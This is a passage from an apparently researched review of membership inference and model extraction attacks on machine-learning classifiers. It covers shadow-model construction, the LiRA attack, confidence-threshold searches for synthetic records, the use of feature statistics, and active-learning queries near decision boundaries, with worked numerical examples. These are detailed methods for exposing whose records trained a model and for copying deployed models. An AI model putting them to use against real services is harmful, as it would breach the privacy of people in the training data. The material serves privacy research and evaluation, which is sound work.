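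Sampling from cubes can also make the difference in confidence between training and held-back records too small. If the attacker splits the shadow dataset at random, many held-back records will have near-copies among the training records, and the shadow model may be almost as confident about them as about the records it trained on. The attacker can avoid this by keeping all records from each cube on the same side of the split.

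The cube is also unsuitable for yes/no features. A cube with a half-width of 0.1 around a purchase record of zeros and ones contains values such as 0.07 and 0.93. These values never occur in the training data, and rounding them gives back the original record. The attacker would have to flip a few entries instead.

### Tests with noisy and small shadow datasets

Truex and colleagues report no test of this generator, and they give no query counts, rate of wrong labels or attack results for records from the cube. When they tested how accurate shadow records have to be, they used real records from the same distribution as the target's training data, with no overlap between the two. They don't name the source of the shadow data in their other experiments, but they describe cross-validation on random samples of 10,000 records, which suggests that those data were real too. Their high attack accuracies,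 up to 95.9 percent on purchase data with 100 classes, are therefore not evidence that the cube works.

Their tests with noise do give some evidence of how much errors in the shadow records matter. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, then added a random amount between 0 and σ to each, raising σ from 0 to 1. The target, shadow and attack models all used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The four datasets were the small colour images of CIFAR-10 and purchase records sorted into 10, 20 or 50 classes. As the noise increased, the attack's accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and held up well on the purchase data. Noise in the record whose membership the attacker wanted to infer reduced accuracy more.

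The result for purchases is weaker than it looks, because the noise is never negative. It adds between 0 and σ to each entry, so even at σ = 1, every original 0 is at most 1 and every original 1 is at least 1. Unless Truex and colleagues capped the values at 1, which they don't mention, the noisy records still contained practically all the information about who had bought what. Flipping entries at random would have been a harder test.

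The noisy records were also made from real ones, so their combinations of features came from real customers. A confidence search can get these combinations wrong, an error that adding noise to real records doesn't reproduce.

In a further test, Truex and colleagues changed the number of shadow records without adding noise. On CIFAR-10 and the purchase data with 50 classes, the attack's accuracy kept rising with the number of records. With 20 classes, it levelled off at about 700 records. With 10 classes, it rose, fell again and levelled off by 1,000. They conclude that attackers should first get accurate data on the person they are interested in, then as many shadow records as possible, and worry least about making each shadow record accurate.

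This advice supports the cube less than it seems to, because the additional records in the test were independent real ones. The cube easily produces many records of doubtful accuracy, but ten records from one cube add much less variety than ten real customers, so a count of 10,000 records from 1,000 cubes would exaggerate how much useful data the attacker has. The results for logistic regression may also not apply to neural networks or decision trees, which can memorize unusual records more easily.

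### Shadow data from a different subject

Truex and colleagues argue that a shadow model has to show how including a record changes a model's output, but doesn't otherwise need to imitate the target. They report that on five of their seven datasets, the most accurate attack used a shadow model of a different type from the target. The types of the shadow and attack models still mattered in some cases, with accuracy ranging from 60 to 91 percent against a decision tree trained on CIFAR-10.

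In *ML-Leaks*, Salem and colleagues applied a similar argument to the data. A shadow model trained on internet newsgroup posts gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 against a classifier of CIFAR-100 images. With photographs of faces as shadow data, both figures were 0.95, the same as with CIFAR-100's own images. Against the newsgroup classifier, purchase records in 10 classes worked better than other newsgroup posts, with a precision of 0.93 compared with 0.88. The transfer failed between these purchase records and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

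Such results suggest that shadow records need not look like the private data at all, but the CIFAR-100 target was easy to attack. It was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, so even a crude attack could tell the two groups apart. On the Adult dataset of census records, where the gap was only two points, Salem and colleagues' attack had a precision and recall of around 0.5 even with shadow data from the same dataset. Poor shadow data therefore does less harm when the target model overfits badly.

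Salem and colleagues' other attack, the threshold on max(p) set with random inputs, needs no shadow data. They found that a threshold that only the top 10 percent of the random inputs exceeded worked well in most cases, while a fixed one, such as 0.5, did not work for all datasets. On several datasets, the attack had an AUC above 0.8, which means that a randomly chosen member had a higher max(p) than a randomly chosen non-member more than 80 percent of the time, but it did poorly on the purchase data with 10 classes. Preparing it took only 1,000 queries, so any attack that needs millions of queries for its shadow records should do clearly better.

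### Finding members with few false alarms

Whether it does better depends on the measure of success. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack should find members while almost never mislabeling non-members, so they measure its true-positive rate (the share of members it finds, also called recall) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members). They usually set the false-positive rate at 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000 non-members, and sometimes at 0.001 percent.

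"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy is misleading. One identifies a known 0.1 percent of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05 percent of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people with certainty and the second is practically useless.

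A simple threshold on the model's confidence in the true class fails in this way. It was right 60 percent of the time on a balanced test against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92 percent test accuracy. But among the 1 percent of images with the highest confidence, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48 percent were members. Many of these were easy images that the model would have classified confidently without training on them.

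Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), accounts for this by estimating how confident a model would be about this particular record if it had not trained on it. To attack Alice's record, the attacker trains many shadow models, half with her record and half without, and converts each model's confidence p in her true class to log(p/(1 − p)). This conversion spreads out values near 1 and makes the scores roughly normal, so a mean and a variance are enough to describe each group.

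Suppose the scores average 4 for the models trained with Alice's record and 1 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's confidence is 0.97, its score is about 3.5. That score is about 20 times as likely for a model trained with her record as for one trained without it, which is strong evidence that the target was trained on her record. If the models trained without her record had also averaged 4, the same confidence would have been no evidence.

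Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA and several older attacks under the same conditions, with 256 shadow models for the attacks that used them:

| Attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence in the true class | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
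| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA is only four percentage points more accurate than Shokri and colleagues' attack, but it finds 28 times as many members at the low false-positive rate. The older attack did badly even though Carlini and colleagues gave it real shadow images, some of them from the target's own training set.

By this standard, the purchase experiment does not settle how useful queried records are. The false alarms calculated earlier correspond to a false-positive rate of about 6 percent with queried records, 7 percent with real ones and 26 percent with records made from feature frequencies. Salem and colleagues' newsgroup attack on CIFAR-100 had a rate of about 6 percent, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues consider rates between 3 and 40 percent, which are common in earlier work, too high to be meaningful in practice.

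The stricter standard also requires better shadow data. LiRA depends on how models not trained on Alice's record would score it, which depends on how many similar patients they trained on. If the attacker's synthetic records include nobody like her, the shadow models may give her true class a low probability. The target model may be confident about her only because it trained on many similar patients. The attacker would take that confidence as evidence that it trained on her record, which is the kind of false alarm the standard is meant to prevent.

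The attacker also needs enough records and shadow models. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, LiRA got worse quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives a range of 32 to 256 and calls this "unaffordable in most realistic scenarios". That seems too strong for small classifiers. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so 256 models would take about 26 hours. For an attacker without data, generating the records may be harder than training the models. At 156 queries per record, a pool of 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would take 7.8 million queries, and images would probably need far more queries each than purchase records did.

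Two papers question the reliability of figures at very low false-positive rates. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that drawing all the shadow datasets from one fixed pool, as Carlini and colleagues did in their main experiments, makes models look more vulnerable than they are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) deals with the choice of threshold. Evaluators often set it using knowledge of who the members are, but a real attacker has to estimate it from the shadow models, and this estimate is unstable at extremely low false-positive rates. If the attacker's records were synthetic, errors in them would also affect the threshold.

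### Mismatched shadow data under the stricter standard

Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA with less suitable shadow data. They used CINIC-10, which combines the CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. The attack worked just as well when the shadow images did not overlap with the target's training set, but its true-positive rate fell when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on the ImageNet pictures.

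The AUC was much higher with the mismatched data, which Carlini and colleagues could not explain. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the mismatched pictures made better shadow data. The good results in *ML-Leaks* for data from other subjects may therefore not hold at low false-positive rates, where Salem and colleagues did not test the attack.

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports an experiment in the opposite direction, with shadow models trained on CIFAR-10 images and a target trained on ImageNet images. Each individual attack did significantly worse than without the mismatch. Combining several attacks helped, but the shadow images were still real photographs of the target's ten classes.

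In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), the attacker has real images of every class except one and tries to identify which images of the missing class were used in training. Attacks that rely on shadow models, including LiRA and a more recent method, fail here. The shadow models have never seen the class, so their scores poorly predict how a model trained on other images of that class would respond. Shokri and colleagues' search may create a similar problem for rare classes, because it had difficulty finding representative records for them.

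### Recent attacks that start from real records

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) calls access to samples that closely resemble the training data a "strong and arguably unrealistic assumption". It describes an alternative for text that needs no shadow data. The attacker slightly alters the target text in several ways and compares the model's scores for the altered versions with its score for the original. This resembles sampling from a cube around the target record instead of around a confident point. According to the paper, such attacks often perform worse than attacks that use shadow models.

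Recent work mostly still assumes that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's. In *TIER* (2026), which is about defending models that return explanations with their predictions, the attacker has a shadow dataset of this kind. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), in its standard setting, splits each real dataset in two, gives one part to the attacker and tests the attack on the other. A brief search of recent preprints found no attack from 2025 or 2026 that makes shadow records for a classifier by searching for confident inputs.

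Some recent attackers do use the target's answers to label real records. Du and colleagues found that when shadow models learn nothing from the target, their scores for a given record vary widely, which makes members and non-members hard to separate. In *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, Xu and Tan (2025) had different reasons for training shadow models to reproduce the target's probability vectors. Doing so removes the need for true labels, and they expected it to transfer signs of membership from the target. Their images came from the same distribution as the target's training data.

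On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, their attack found 20.4 percent of members with shadow models trained on the target's answers and 19.8 percent with shadow models trained on true labels, a difference within the margins they report. When they replaced their neural network for recognizing members with LiRA's statistical test, the target's answers did slightly worse than true labels, at 18.1 percent compared with 19.2. The target's answers were about as useful as true labels when the images were real, so an attacker who has unlabelled records of the right kind can get each one's probability vector with a single query and doesn't need to search for confident inputs.

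## What feature statistics add to the threshold: a worked example

An attacker without real records may still have statistics about them, such as how often customers buy each product or which diseases tend to occur together. These statistics can make the records that pass the threshold much more realistic, because the classifier estimates how likely each class is for a given record but not how common the record is. An attacker who relies on the threshold alone gets the common and rare records of a class in whatever proportions the proposal distribution produces.

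### What the kept records are a sample of

Let q(x) be the probability that the attacker proposes record x, and let p_c(x) be the model's confidence in class c for that record. Suppose the attacker keeps each candidate with a probability equal to p_c(x), the rule that Shokri and colleagues apply to records above their threshold. The share of record x among the kept records is then

q(x) · p_c(x) / Σ q(x′) · p_c(x′),

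where the sum runs over all possible records.

Now make two assumptions. The proposals come from the true population, so q(x) = P(x), and the model's outputs equal the true class probabilities, so p_c(x) = P(c | x). The sum then equals P(c), the share of the population in class c, and Bayes' rule gives

P(x) · P(c | x) / P(c) = P(x | c).

The kept records therefore follow the true distribution of class c. A threshold t removes the records with confidence below t, so the attacker loses the members of the class that look as if they belong to another. The proportions among the remaining records don't change.

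The formula also limits how far the filter can correct bad proposals. For two records that both pass, the ratio of their shares among the kept records is the ratio of their proposal probabilities times the ratio of their confidences. Both confidences are between t and 1, so the filter can change the records' relative frequency by a factor of at most 1/t, which is 1.25 for a threshold of 0.8. If the attacker keeps everything that passes, the filter does not change their relative frequency at all. If one record is 49 times as common as another in the population, nearly all of that difference has to come from the proposals.

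An attacker who met both assumptions would not need to reject any records. They could query the classifier once per record and draw the record's label at random from the returned probability vector, which would give them records of all classes in the right proportions.

### A shop with two products

Suppose an office-supply shop records whether each customer bought a printer and whether they bought ink. Its model predicts whether the customer works from home (class 1). In the table, (1,0) means the customer bought a printer but no ink. The numbers are invented, and the model's confidences equal the true class probabilities.

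| Record (printer, ink) | Share of real customers | Confidence in class 1 | Share of real class 1 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 49% | 0.95 | 93.1% |
| (1,0) | 1% | 0.90 | 1.8% |
| (0,1) | 1% | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| (0,0) | 49% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

With a threshold of 0.8, only the two kinds of record with a printer can pass. This removes the 5.1 percent of class 1 who did not buy a printer. Among the rest of the class, 98 percent bought both products.

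Under uniform proposals, each of the four records has a probability of 0.25. The attacker keeps (1,1) at a rate of 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 per query and (1,0) at a rate of 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. Only 51 percent of the kept records are therefore (1,1). The rest are printer buyers without ink, who are rare among real customers. If the attacker kept every record above the threshold, without the random draw, the split would be even.

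The next table repeats the calculation for other proposal distributions.

| What the attacker uses to make proposals | (1,1) among kept records | Queries per kept record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform proposals) | 51% | 2.2 |
| The frequency of each product | 51% | 2.2 |
| An estimate that 40% of customers buy both | 81% | 2.1 |
| The true figure, 49% | 98% | 2.1 |

Half of all customers bought a printer and half bought ink. Knowing these frequencies doesn't help the attacker, because drawing each feature independently at 50 percent is the same as drawing uniformly. The attacker also needs to know how often customers bought both products, and in this small case that one number is enough to work out the other combinations. If 49 percent bought both, then 1 percent bought only a printer, 1 percent bought only ink, and 49 percent bought neither.

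Better statistics hardly change the number of queries in this example. They also barely change the average confidence of the kept records, which is 0.93 with uniform proposals and 0.95 with the true joint frequencies. An attacker who looked only at these averages would miss most of the improvement in the dataset.

The proposals also determine how much the model's mistakes matter. Suppose only half of the customers at (1,0) work from home, but the model returns 0.90 because the training data contained few of them. This mistake affects 49 percent of the kept records under uniform proposals, but only 2 percent when the proposals follow the true joint frequencies.

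### Independent and joint sampling

Single-feature frequencies are more useful when they are far from 50 percent. If only 10 percent of customers bought ink, whether or not they had bought a printer, uniform proposals would put ink in 51 percent of the kept records. Proposals that used the right frequency for each product would put it in the correct share, about 10 percent. The same may apply to the purchase data with 600 products. A uniformly random record contains about 300 of them, probably far more than most real customers bought.

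Feature frequencies within a class can help even when overall frequencies don't. In the example, 95 percent of class 1 customers bought a printer and 93 percent bought ink. An attacker who knew these two figures could draw each feature independently at these rates, apply the threshold alone, and get (1,1) in 93 percent of the kept records. These figures are also a kind of co-occurrence statistic, since they link each feature to the class.

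Truex and colleagues describe an independent version of statistics-based generation, which also draws the class label from its own distribution. In the example, half of the (1,1) records would then get the label "works from home", compared with 95 percent of real customers with both products. Querying the target model fixes this, because the label then depends on the features. But to capture the connection between printer and ink, the attacker would need to draw the features jointly.

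Complete joint statistics are seldom realistic, because a full description of 600 yes/no features would need 2⁶⁰⁰ − 1 numbers. Frequencies for every pair of products would take 179,700 numbers and still would not determine how often three or more products occur together. An attacker might have only the most important pairs. The table suggests that even rough figures can help, since the estimate of 40 percent raises the share of (1,1) from 51 to 81 percent.

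### Why hill climbing only loosely follows the derivation

Only the initial random draw in Shokri and colleagues' algorithm matches the derivation. Later candidates are modified copies of accepted records, so they don't come from a fixed distribution q(x), and the algorithm is most likely to return records that the hill-climbing search reaches easily.

The shop example is small enough to calculate this exactly. If the attacker changes one feature at a time and allows enough queries, the climb returns (1,1) in 65 percent of its successful runs, compared with 51 percent for independent uniform proposals. Runs that start at (0,1) can reach (1,1) by adding a printer, but they cannot move to (0,0), where the confidence is lower. Swapping the two low confidences, so that the model returns 0.05 at (0,1) and 0.10 at (0,0), reduces the share of (1,1) to 42 percent, even though neither record can pass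 the threshold.

A sampler that follows the derivation more closely, such as the Metropolis algorithm, can accept a candidate with a lower score, with probability equal to the ratio of that score to the current one. If the score is P(x) · p_c(x) and the proposed changes are symmetric, a long enough run visits records in the right proportions for class c. But the attacker needs P(x) to calculate that score, and so still needs population statistics even with a better search rule.

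### Estimating frequencies from the kept records

In Truex and colleagues' description, the attacker uses known feature frequencies to help choose which instances to send to the model. An attacker could also try the reverse, counting how often each feature occurs in the kept records and then drawing new records at those frequencies.

The cross-entropy method works this way. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, explain it with a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. The searcher can submit any list and learn how many positions are right. They start with a frequency of 0.5 for each position and repeat three steps:

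1. Draw 50 lists at the current frequencies and get their scores.
2. Select the top tenth.
3. Replace the frequency of each position with the share of the selected lists that have a 1 there.

In their run, the frequencies matched the hidden list after three rounds, or 150 queries. After the first round, the frequencies at two positions that should have been 1 had fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, but later rounds corrected them. Independent random draws would take 1,024 queries on average, as calculated earlier for ten yes/no features.

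For a confidence search, the score would be p_c(x). The selection threshold can start low and rise with each round, which helps when almost no uniformly sampled candidates reach 0.8. The method finds high-scoring records efficiently, but the records it keeps don't reflect the population's frequencies unless the proposals did.

In the shop example, all the records kept from uniform proposals include a printer, and 51 percent include ink. New records drawn at these frequencies include printers and ink at the same rates. The attacker has learned that the model associates printers with class 1. But the ink rate is almost the same as the 50 percent in the attacker's own proposals, whereas 98 percent of real customers who bought a printer also bought ink.

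Drawing each feature separately from its own frequency can also destroy combinations that the search found. Suppose a different model were confident in class 1 only when a customer bought both products or neither. The kept records would be half (1,1) and half (0,0), so each product would have a frequency of 50 percent. Half of the new records would contain exactly one product and fail the threshold. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms are search methods that draw candidates from a probability model and update the model from the best ones. Some versions also model relationships between features and could preserve the two combinations, but they would still learn them from the attacker's candidates instead of from real customers.

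### How repeated rounds narrow the sample

Repeating the process can reduce variety in two ways. The first comes from small differences in confidence. If the attacker keeps each record with a probability equal to the classifier's confidence in it, each round multiplies the odds of ink by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Starting from 50 percent, the expected share of records with ink is 63 percent after 10 rounds, 94 percent after 50 and 98 percent after 72. The true share among printer buyers is also 98 percent, but the attacker could not tell from the results when to stop. With further rounds, the share keeps rising towards 100 percent, whatever proportion of real customers bought ink.

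The second is chance, which matters even when the model ignores a feature. Suppose the attacker keeps 100 records in a round and 54 of them contain ink. The next round starts from 54 percent instead of 50, and later random changes build on this one. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) calls this accumulation of random changes genetic drift. Averaged over many runs, the frequency of a feature that doesn't affect the score stays at 50 percent, but in a single run it tends to move close to 0 or 100 percent and stay there for a long time.

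*Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* (Doerr and Zheng, 2019) proves that when each round's frequencies come only from the records selected in that round, the expected time until an irrelevant feature's frequency is stuck at 0 or 1 is proportional to the number of records selected. Keeping ten times as many records therefore delays the loss by roughly a factor of ten. By the paper's results, with 1,000 selected records per round, such a feature's frequency has at least a 91 percent chance of staying between 25 and 75 percent for ten rounds. With 100 records, the bound is too weak to guarantee anything.

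The attacker can slow the drift by averaging the new frequencies with the old ones. If the new records get a weight of ρ, the time before a frequency settles at 0 or 1 grows with 1/ρ², so a weight of 0.1 makes it about 100 times as long. Learning about features that do affect the score also slows down, but only by a factor of roughly ten. Another common safeguard is to keep every frequency between 1/D and 1 − 1/D, where D is the number of features. With 600 features, this prevents a product from disappearing but still allows its frequency to fall to 1 in 600.

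This loss of variety is often acceptable when the only goal is the highest score, but it is more serious for a shadow dataset. That is because products that don't affect the class still distinguish one customer from another, and a shadow model trained on near-identical records has little to memorize about each one.

### Correcting the kept records with a population model

One version of the cross-entropy method takes the original population into account. De Boer and colleagues use it to estimate the probability of rare events, such as a telephone network rejecting a call. They sample from a distribution altered to make the event more common, then weight each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. They omit this weight in the optimization version because the starting frequencies there are arbitrary.

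*Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) uses such weights to design proteins with a predictive model. It starts from the same Bayes step as above, with the probability of a desired property in place of the confidence in a class. Each candidate's weight is its probability of having the property, multiplied by the ratio of its probability in a model of realistic inputs to its probability in the current search distribution.

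In the shop example with uniform proposals, the population part of the weight is 0.49/0.25 = 1.96 for (1,1) and 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 for (1,0). Applying it to the kept records restores the share of (1,1) to 98 percent. An attacker who knew only the frequency of each product would calculate a weight of 1 for both records, and the share would remain at 51 percent. The correction lets an attacker search with proposals that differ from the population and then adjust for the difference, but it doesn't supply statistics the attacker lacks.

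Brookes and colleagues tested their method on protein fluorescence. They trained their predictive models on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of a dataset, then searched for brighter ones, with 10,000 candidates per run. They used a separate model's output as the true brightness. The three methods that had no model of realistic sequences found candidates with high predicted brightness but low true brightness. One of these was the method from Brookes and Listgarten's *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), which is similar to the new method but lacks the population part of the weight. The new method reached the highest true brightness of the eight compared.

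This is good evidence that searching for a high score alone can lead to unrealistic inputs, and that a population model can prevent this. But Brookes and colleagues had 5,000 real sequences to learn from, and an attacker with a few public averages would have a much cruder model of what realistic inputs look like.

### Tests of public statistics without a threshold

Published tests provide more evidence on feature statistics alone than on statistics combined with a threshold. Shokri and colleagues, for example, did not filter their frequency-based purchase records by confidence. In *First to Possess His Statistics*, Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) tested the use of statistics for model extraction. For each numerical feature, they drew values from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. They sent these records to the target model and trained a surrogate on all the answers,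 regardless of confidence.

The statistics made little difference on datasets with few features. On census records with 14 features and diabetes records with 9, the surrogate was about as accurate as one trained on uniformly random queries. On heart-rhythm records with 279 features and 16 classes, it was significantly more accurate. Knowing the mean and variance worked better than knowing only the minimum and maximum on all four datasets. However, the statistics came from a separate part of the same dataset as the target's training records, so they were probably more accurate than public figures would be.

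In a more realistic test, Tasumi and colleagues used published medical studies to find the mean and variance of five of the eight diabetes features, but only for patients who had the disease. They drew the other three features uniformly. Compared with the earlier test, the surrogate's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and its agreement with the target model's predictions fell by 30. They attribute this mainly to the lack of figures for healthy patients. Statistics for one class can misrepresent the whole population, but they might still be useful to an attacker who wants only records of that class.

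The limits of independent sampling were clearer with handwritten digits. After 37,500 queries, the surrogate was only 35 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for an older attack that started with some real images. A picture made from separate statistics for each pixel looks nothing like a digit, because the shape depends on which pixels are dark together. Real records also helped with the heart-rhythm data, where making them about a tenth of the 380 queries raised the surrogate's agreement with the target by almost 10 points, to 65 percent. The gain may have come from the combinations of values that real records contain and separate means and variances leave out, but the test did not isolate that cause.

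Recent work on model extraction tends not to choose queries for realism or high confidence. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes attacks that use data similar to the target's training data from data-free attacks, which generate queries that are as informative as possible about the target. *TabKD* (2026) focuses on tabular data and varies the combinations of feature ranges. It criticizes TabExtractor, a 2025 entropy-maximizing method, for not covering these combinations systematically, which can leave its queries with too little variety when there are many features. Covering many combinations makes sense for an attacker who wants to copy a model's answers for all inputs. In the shop example, it would mean querying all four records about equally often, so an attacker who wanted realistic class 1 customers would still need to know how rarely people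 buy a printer without ink.

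## Confident points as the starting set for active learning

An attacker who wants to copy a classifier needs to know where its labels change, and confident points alone do not show this. They could still serve as a start. Truex and colleagues mention in a single sentence that query-based generation can provide the seed for active learning. As a procedure, the combination might look like this:

1. Run the threshold search until there are kept points for every class.
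2. Train a surrogate model on these points, using the target model's predicted classes as labels.
3. Use the surrogate to choose further inputs.
4. Send these to the target, add its answers to the training set, retrain the surrogate, and go back to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

Truex and colleagues do not specify a rule for step 3, and they want a shadow dataset rather than a copy. Their version of active learning extends the labels of a few records to many others. Confident points suit it quite well because, as with the cube procedure, copied labels are more reliable around a very confident point than around one near the boundary. The case for them is weaker when the learner picks its own queries, because many selection rules prioritize inputs whose class is in doubt.

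### Rules for choosing the next input

Active-learning methods differ in where the candidate inputs come from. In pool-based selection, the learner scores a large collection of unlabelled inputs and requests labels for the best ones. In query synthesis, the learner generates its own inputs. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argue that query synthesis describes an attacker better, because an attacker can send any input and may know nothing about the real data. They also point out that any query-synthesis algorithm works as an extraction attack with the same number of queries, since the attacker can run it with the target model as the labeller.

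Methods also differ in how they score candidates. Uncertainty sampling picks the input on which the surrogate is least certain. With two classes, this is the input whose probabilities are closest to 50 percent. With more classes, uncertainty can be measured in several ways, and these can disagree. If the surrogate returns (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) for one input and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for another, choosing the lowest top probability selects the second input, but choosing the smallest gap between the top two probabilities selects the first. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) includes an attack that uses a third measure, picking the inputs that need the smallest change to alter the surrogate's label.

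The surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer, so scoring a million candidates requires no queries to the target. But the quality of its scores is limited by its training set, and it can assign high confidence to a label that the target would not give.

Diversity-based selection picks inputs that differ from those already labelled. A simple version picks the candidate farthest from its nearest labelled point. This spreads the queries over the input space, including places where the surrogate is confident. A learner can also combine uncertainty and diversity, for example by shortlisting uncertain inputs and then choosing a varied set from them.

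### Human labellers and model labellers

Query synthesis failed in an early test with human labellers. Eric Baum had designed an algorithm that trains a neural network partly on inputs it constructs and submits for labelling. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Baum reported on an attempt to use it for recognizing handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels. The algorithm constructed images such as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, which people could not label reliably. It chose these images because they lay between two classes, which also made them hard for people to label.

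The method had worked when another network supplied the labels. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang describe a proof that the algorithm can learn networks with up to four hidden units in a reasonable time, and tests in which it learned much more complicated functions. For comparison, they trained networks on random examples in the standard way and reached 97 percent accuracy on a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units. On targets with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, or 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, they stopped after 150 hours of computing, when the networks fitted only 90 percent of the training data.

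A deployed classifier is the second kind of labeller. It returns a probability vector for any input, whether a blur or a clear 5. The label it gives a blur is correct by definition for an attacker who wants to copy the classifier, because the goal is to reproduce its outputs, but that label is of little use to an attacker who wants realistic records.

Synthesized queries have another limit, which also applies when the labeller is a model. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a result by Eisenberg and Rivest that these queries cannot reduce the number of random examples a learner needs for a general guarantee of accuracy on future inputs. As in the shop example, the target's answers show how it labels an input but not how often that input occurs.

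### The gap around the boundary

A model with a single feature shows the problem with confident starting points. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the target's probability for class 1 be

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.6))).

The boundary between the classes is at x = 0.6, where p is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker keeps x only if p is at most 0.1 (x at most about 0.38, class 0) or at least 0.9 (x at least about 0.82, class 1). None of the kept points, however many there are, will lie in the gap between these x values, which is about 0.44 wide and contains the boundary.

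Suppose the search has kept the five points 0.05, 0.25, 0.36, 0.85 and 0.95. The target labels the first three class 0 and the last two class 1. A surrogate with its boundary anywhere between 0.36 and 0.85 labels all five correctly. With its boundary at 0.40, it would label every input between 0.40 and 0.60 differently from the target, which is a fifth of the range.

With uncertainty sampling, the learner queries the point where the surrogate's prediction is least certain. If the surrogate places its boundary midway between the nearest points with different labels, that point is the midpoint, and each query halves the interval between them.

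| Query | Input | Target's probability for class 1 | The boundary must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.51 | 0.360 and 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.24 | 0.483 and 0.605 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.36 | 0.544 and 0.605 |
| 4 | 0.574 | 0.44 | 0.574 and 0.605 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.47 | 0.590 and 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.597 | 0.49 | 0.597 and 0.605 |

Six queries reduce the interval from 0.49 to less than 0.01. The threshold filter would have rejected all six inputs, since their highest confidence is 0.76, at query 2.

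In one dimension, a poor start therefore adds few queries. Ten random points would leave an interval of about 0.18 around the boundary on average, and halving would bring this below 0.01 in five queries instead of six. Discarding the rejected candidates wastes more queries. With uniform proposals, 56 percent of candidates pass this filter, so an attacker needs about 18 queries to keep ten points. The other eight all fall in the gap, and adding them to the training set would reduce the unknown interval to about 0.10 on average before the learner made its first query.

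The diversity rule would also start at 0.605, because the largest gap between the confident points is around the boundary. It would then divide its queries between both sides of the boundary, and after that among all the other gaps. It would need more than 60 queries to locate the boundary as precisely as uncertainty sampling does in six.

The spread can be worth the extra queries if the starting points miss one of the target's boundaries. Suppose a different target also assigned class 1 to inputs between 0.10 and 0.20. The points at 0.05 and 0.25 are both labeled 0, so the surrogate would predict class 0 with high confidence throughout that range, and uncertainty sampling would not query it. The diversity rule would query 0.15 on its fourth turn, and the result would show the mistake.

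### Boundaries with many features

With many features, an attacker can still search along one line at a time. If two records have different labels, the target must switch labels somewhere on the line between them, and repeatedly halving that line finds a point where it does. For a linear boundary in d dimensions, d well-chosen points of this kind are enough to determine the boundary. With ten features and seven halvings per line, the search would take about 70 queries.

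Any two records with different labels can serve as the ends of these lines, whether they are confident points or borderline ones. Shorter lines are preferable because they take fewer halvings.

A hill-climbing search may already have produced such pairs. In the invented run through the shopping records, the classifier gave another group the highest probability for the record in the eighth query. By the tenth query, the search had changed four of that record's features, and group c had the highest probability. The attacker could find where the label switched by making these four changes one at a time, or in two queries with a binary search. An attacker who saves only the final record loses this information.

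### Solving for the parameters

All this assumes that the learner uses only the label from each answer. An attacker who can run a threshold search also sees the probabilities, and these can make active learning unnecessary. In the one-feature example,

log(p/(1 − p)) = 10x − 6,

which is a straight line, so any two different inputs determine it. At x = 0.2, the target returns 0.018, which gives −4. At x = 0.9, it returns 0.953, which gives 3. The slope is therefore 7/0.7 = 10, the intercept is −6, and the line crosses zero at x = 0.6. Both of these inputs would pass the 0.9 threshold. With exact probabilities, an attacker can find the boundary without querying anywhere near it.

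Confident answers are more sensitive to rounding, however. A small error in p changes log(p/(1 − p)) about 13 times as much at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.5. At x = 0, the true probability is 0.0025. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 0.00, so the attacker could not calculate the logarithm.

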